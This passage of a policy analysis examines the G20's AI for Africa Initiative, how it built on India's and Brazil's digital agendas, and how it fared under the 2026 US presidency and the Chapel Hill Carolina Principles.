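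UNESCO has sometimes helped develop policy as well as diagnose problems. In Pakistan, it contributed to the draft national AI policy, according to Digital Watch's *Pakistan’s digital transformation highlighted as UNESCO advances AI ethics*. But this, too, appears to be part of UNESCO's ordinary work.

Outside donors pay for much of that work. UNESCO lists projects in 15 countries funded by the Patrick McGovern Foundation, projects in 24 countries with Japanese funding, and one project in 18 countries funded by the European Commission. The facility would probably need similar donors. Without them, it may add little to the help UNESCO already gave.

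UNESCO continued to train officials in 2026 through a six-month programme for participants from Africa and small island states. The officials apply UNESCO's assessment tools to real problems in their own countries. The ITU lists the programme as the "AI Ethics Action Cohorts", and there is no evidence that it belongs to the facility.

### Pledges and activity since the launch

On 1 October 2025, the second day of the Cape Town conference, the UK announced two projects, which the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* presents as a response to the AI for Africa Initiative. The first is a £2.75 million alliance, with £1 million from the UK, to test which AI tools work in Africa and Asia. The second is a hub for AI safety at the University of Cape Town. IDRC, the Canadian agency that co-funds the hub, counts it as the twelfth lab in a network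 that the UK and Canada already supported, so the hub partly extends existing aid. Testing tools and studying risks are worthwhile, but neither project is designed to give African developers more computing power.

Other partners were less specific. Germany expressed "strong interest" in the commitments G20 members had made, according to BMZ Digital.Global, which gives no figure for any German contribution. UNESCO announced plans to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial personnel.

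Much larger sums appear in announcements with similar names, which are easy to confuse with the initiative:

- The United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for an "AI for development initiative" in Africa at the Johannesburg summit, as The Express Tribune's *UAE announces $1b AI investment in Africa* (2025) reports. The country attended as a guest and isn't a G20 member.
- The B20, the G20's business group, announced a $100 million fund for start-ups. WeeTracker reports that it still had to settle the fund's governance and find its main investors before taking applications.
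- African governments want to set up a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, a goal they adopted in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*. It is unclear whether this is the fund that the South Centre mentioned.
- The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies endorsed in 2024, works on data, computing power and talent in Africa, according to UNDP, the UN's development agency. It closely resembles the initiative in content but is a separate scheme.

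There was some reason for optimism at the time of the summit. *Africa at the centre*, published by the African technology outlet TechCabal, described the declaration as a start in moving beyond talk of inclusion to "frameworks of action and infrastructure". A year later, there is no public sign that anyone has built infrastructure through the initiative.

The African Union has remained active on AI in other ways. African leaders discussed it at the Union's summit in February 2026, where Ethiopia's prime minister set out plans for an AI university, according to ITWeb Africa's *AU Summit highlights Africa’s AI ambitions*. In April, the AU Peace and Security Council (2026) reaffirmed "Africa's sovereign right to harness artificial intelligence". When the Union announced its agreement with Google, it cited the continental strategy as a guide and didn't mention the G20 initiative. The Union is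 still pursuing the aims it brought to the G20, but there is little evidence that it is using the platform it helped to design.

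## What South Africa kept from India and Brazil, and what lasted into 2026

The AI for Africa Initiative was South Africa's idea, but many of its aims came from India, which chaired the G20 in 2023, and Brazil, which chaired it in 2024. The United States, which took over in December 2025, kept some of the wording the three countries had shared but kept almost nothing about Africa.

### India's digital public infrastructure

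India's main digital theme was digital public infrastructure, which suited India because it had already built the India Stack, a set of open digital systems that anyone can build software on. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The G20 Gathers*, the G20's agreement on the subject made the India Stack the focus of attention.

Digital economy ministers reached that agreement in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023. Russia rejected the part of the text on the war in Ukraine, but every member accepted the rest, as the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) records. The ministers welcomed a voluntary framework for building and governing digital public infrastructure. They also welcomed India's plan for a Global Digital Public Infrastructure Repository, an online collection of tools and experience. A ministry setting up a digital identity system, for example, could look up how other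 countries built theirs.

India also wanted to help poorer countries pay for such systems. It proposed the One Future Alliance, a voluntary scheme through which governments, companies, donors and others would provide training, technical help and funding. Ministers and leaders only noted the proposal. Marcelo Martinez, a Brazilian diplomat who worked on his country's presidency, said at a July 2025 discussion between Brazilian and South African officials that India "practically gave it up". Digital Watch's *Digital Cooperation for Inclusive Development* (2025) transcribes the discussion.

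Martinez also explained that such schemes tend to fail because, when a presidency raises infrastructure financing in the Sherpa Track, several countries object that money is outside the group's mandate. This may be partly why South Africa's AI initiative had no budget.

In Bengaluru, the ministers mentioned AI only as one of the topics that Brazil planned to work on. A few weeks later, the G20 leaders said more about it in the New Delhi declaration, under the heading "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All". They undertook to share AI's benefits equitably and to use it for the Sustainable Development Goals. They also promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that would account for the risks.

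### Brazil's turn to inequality

Martinez recalled that governments talked mostly about risks at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Brazil wanted the G20 to discuss who would benefit from the technology. G20 digital ministers warned in their Maceió declaration of 13 September 2024 that AI could widen divides within and between countries (G20, 2024). They called for cooperation on training, joint research and voluntary technology transfer, and wanted developing countries to be able to use data and computing power.

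Brazil also prepared an annex on AI with UNESCO's support. In it, the G20 lists what a country needs to develop and use AI, including physical and digital infrastructure, skilled people, research capacity, and data on local languages and cultures. The list is close to the four building blocks of the AI for Africa Initiative, which South Africa launched a year later. Brazil and UNESCO also produced a toolkit for assessing how ready a country is for AI, which overlaps with the help that the Technology Policy Assistance Facility is supposed to give.

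Brazil's riskiest topic was information integrity, roughly people's ability to get accurate and reliable information. Martinez said Brazil had feared that other members would reject the topic as outside the group's mandate. They accepted it, and Brazilian official João Brant called this the first time the G20 had recognised the problem of disinformation (DT Next's *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation*).

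Brazil's presidency also led to a UNESCO fund for work on false information about climate change. By July 2025, its first call had drawn more than 500 project proposals, though Brazil was still the only contributor. Martinez thought the fund worked because Brazil had never framed it as a G20 initiative, so it needed only the countries that wanted to join.

Groups outside government asked for much more. Three days before the ministers met, four of the G20's engagement groups, which represent civil society, labour, think tanks and women, published a joint statement on AI. In the C20, L20, T20 and W20's *São Luís Declaration* (2024), they called for:

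- "Data justice", which they took to mean avoiding discrimination and acknowledging global inequalities of power.
- Mandatory disclosure of human rights assessments for high-risk uses of AI.
- Fair pay for the workers who label data for AI systems, often in very precarious jobs.
- Development aid to help poorer countries take part in AI.
- A scientific panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel and based in the global South.

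The ministers took note of the engagement groups' work in general but did not make any disclosure mandatory. Some of the groups' concerns returned during South Africa's presidency. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa said at the July 2025 discussion that the work on data governance by Brazil's think-tank and civil society groups ran through all the themes of their South African successors. South Africa's texts also called for fair payment for language data, but not for data labelling.

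### The three presidencies compared

| | India, 2023 | Brazil, 2024 | South Africa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main digital theme | Digital public infrastructure | Digital inclusion and information integrity | Digital inclusion, AI and data governance |
| Wording on AI | "For good and for all", "pro-innovation" | Much the same, with more on inequality and local languages | Much the same, with payment for language data and "sovereign AI" |
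| New instruments | Infrastructure repository; One Future Alliance (proposed) | AI readiness toolkit; UNESCO fund on climate information | AI Task Force; AI for Africa Initiative; Technology Policy Assistance Facility |
| Africa | African Union joined the G20; no AI scheme for Africa | Leaders wanted Africa's voice "amplified"; no AI scheme for Africa | A platform for AI in Africa |
| Agreement among ministers | All members, except on Ukraine | All members | Chair's statements only |
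| Agreement among leaders | All members | Adopted, with Argentine objections | 19 of 21 members |

The Johannesburg declaration draws heavily on Brazil's G20 presidency. In Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, the G20 leaders had already written that AI governance should include the voices of developed and developing countries, and that the UN had a role alongside other forums. They also took New Delhi's list of issues that "must be addressed" and added data governance at the end, where it also appears in the Johannesburg list.

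The Cape Town working group text is just as close to its predecessor. In the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), South Africa repeated Maceió's commitment to "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly" AI policy. The United States had accepted that wording in 2024 but rejected the 2025 statement containing it, probably more because of the change of administration in Washington than because of anything South Africa changed in the passage on AI.

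South Africa did more to extend the work on digital public infrastructure. Its new documents included a framework for measuring public value. Jim Paterson, a South African official at the July 2025 discussion, said governments usually judge an infrastructure project by a single use. For example, a digital identity system built to pay welfare benefits may later help people open bank accounts or register a business, but the original assessment would leave out those later uses. The framework is meant to help governments count them when they decide what to build.

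The other document was a set of guidelines for governing this infrastructure. South Africa described the guidelines as flexible and voluntary. The ministers' meeting noted both documents. South Africa also recalled India's repository and the idea of a financing initiative "as articulated during the Indian Presidency", but didn't name the One Future Alliance.

On information integrity, South Africa shifted the focus from disinformation in general to deepfakes. It also took up Brazil's concern with local languages. Paterson suggested that developers could use the South African public broadcaster's large collection of indigenous-language material to build language models for public services and for the broadcaster itself.

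The AI Task Force was new, but the Rio leaders had already said they looked forward to a "High-Level Initiative/Task-Force on Artificial Intelligence and Innovation" under South Africa. By adding data governance to the title, South Africa made control over data a condition of fair AI, whereas Brazil's leaders had treated it as one item in a long list. The platform for Africa was also new. India and Brazil had both written about developing countries in general, without setting up an AI scheme for any one region.

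### One programme or three national agendas?

Officials involved in the three presidencies tend to describe them as one effort. Paterson said the G20 is not well designed for the concerns of developing countries, and that South Africa was fortunate to follow Indonesia, India and Brazil because it had something to build on. At the same discussion, the ITU's G20 sherpa said the work on digital public infrastructure had started under India, developed under Brazil and was maturing under South Africa. Brazilian officials also briefed their South African counterparts before the handover.

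Shared wording is limited evidence of coordination between presidencies, because negotiators reuse old text whoever holds the presidency. For example, Japan's phrase "data free flow with trust" appears in the Indian, Brazilian and South African texts. The Rio leaders' plan for a task force is stronger evidence, because it shows that Brazil and South Africa coordinated in advance.

But each presidency also chose subjects that suited its domestic interests. India promoted the kind of infrastructure it had already built. Paterson pointed out that Brazil took up disinformation while it was in dispute with social media companies. Asked what South Africa's presidency should be remembered for, he said that it might be "a little bit nationalistic", but the country wanted to put the energy from the G20 into its work at home.

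The funding also suggests separate agendas. South Africa did not revive the One Future Alliance as a scheme of its own, and no other country had paid into Brazil's UNESCO fund by July 2025. In a common programme, one would expect the three countries to support each other's projects, or at least try to. They seem to have shared an approach to drafting but mostly pursued their own projects.

This made South Africa's projects vulnerable. Paterson thought it might be a while before several developing countries in a row held the presidency again, and the ITU's sherpa did not know what would happen under the next presidency.

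### South Africa's exclusion

In late November 2025, Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20. The group has no procedure for expelling a member, so South Africa still belongs to it, but the host controls who attends the meetings. South Africa lost both its place at the meetings and the previous chair's usual role of helping its successor, so it could not defend its AI projects in the year when they most needed defending.

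The United States also narrowed the agenda to deregulation, energy supply and new technology. AI therefore remained a priority, but the United States wanted governments to avoid slowing it down, whereas South Africa had asked how poorer countries could get a fair share of it.

Technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Shortly before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk joined by video.

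### What the ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

The ministers adopted a general statement and a set of policy guidelines called the Carolina Principles. A third text, the AI Prosperity Objectives, deals with skills. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the principles call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published version of the principles contains no such clause.

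The commitments in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) are milder. Ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate" and to write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. A health regulator, for instance, would deal with AI in medical devices. The ministers also want governments to consider what people lose when regulation delays a useful technology. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said commercial drone deliveries did need new rules (IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026)).

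A government that wants an AI regulator can therefore still create one, but its opponents can now cite a G20 text against it. The approach works best in countries that already have strong sector regulators. Developing countries without them could argue that their gaps are the kind that justify new rules.

Most of South Africa's other priorities are missing or much weaker:

| South Africa's priority | Chapel Hill texts |
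|---|---|
| AI for Africa | No mention of Africa |
| Developing countries | One mention, on help with intellectual property systems |
| Inclusion | Benefits and AI skills "for all our peoples"; nothing on digital divides |
| Data governance | Not mentioned by name; references to privacy and data protection |
| Computing power | Support for investment in "connectivity, data, and computing resources" |
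| G20 AI Principles | Acknowledged |
| Sustainable Development Goals | No mention |

The 2019 AI Principles lasted because every member had already accepted them. "Pro-innovation" policy has lasted too, and the United States made it the first of six themes in the Chapel Hill ministers' statement (G20, 2026). The New Delhi and Rio declarations had paired the phrase with promises to share AI's benefits equitably. In Chapel Hill, the ministers wrote that the benefits would be "widely shared", mainly by training workers and investing in growth.

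Some of South Africa's language reappeared with a different meaning. The ministers supported "fair and appropriate remuneration", but in a passage about intellectual property and trade secrets. South Africa had used similar words about communities whose stories and languages go into training data. Those communities often have no copyright or patent to enforce, so the Chapel Hill wording would do little for them.

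The ministers also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, which resembles the right to regulate in the Cape Town text. Yet the barriers they want to address include "unnecessary data localization mandates", meaning rules that make companies keep data in the country. An African government that requires sensitive records to stay in the country could still argue that its rule is necessary, but it would be arguing against the text's assumption that such rules are often a problem.

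The promise of training is probably the most useful part for African countries. In the AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026), ministers promised to promote AI skills, including for people with little exposure to AI or science. Companies and universities in G20 countries are supposed to help through a voluntary AI Prosperity Compact. But the ministers set no amount or target, and they wrote mainly about their own populations. Most Africans outside South Africa would benefit only if the African Union's membership counts as covering them, or if the companies choose to work more widely.

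### Was South Africa among those that agreed?

South Africa almost certainly did not agree to the ministers' statement from Chapel Hill. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "we had all 20 countries agree". The G20 has 21 members, so his figure would fit if every member except South Africa had agreed, counting the African Union and the European Union as countries. Lutnick may also have been using the number loosely, because of the group's name. The statement does not list its signatories. It opens with "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", much as the Johannesburg declaration was issued in the name of the leaders "who gathered" there.

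If the African Union took part, it was the only African member present. It is unclear whether it tried to have the text mention Africa.

Lutnick called the result a "historic moment of unity" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026)). That claim is awkward given the US complaint about the lack of consensus in Johannesburg. The United States chose to stay away from that summit, whereas South Africa was excluded in 2026. Consensus is much easier to reach when the host can leave out a member that might object.

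The leaders' summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Its declaration could still mention Africa, but the Chapel Hill texts contain no wording on Africa for negotiators to start from. Britain hosts the next summit in 2027 and South Korea the one after, according to allAfrica's *G20 Leaders Announce Plans to Broaden Africa's Role in Group*. The 2026 host decided to exclude South Africa, so Britain can invite it back. The AI projects Britain announced in Cape Town also link it more directly to South Africa's agenda.
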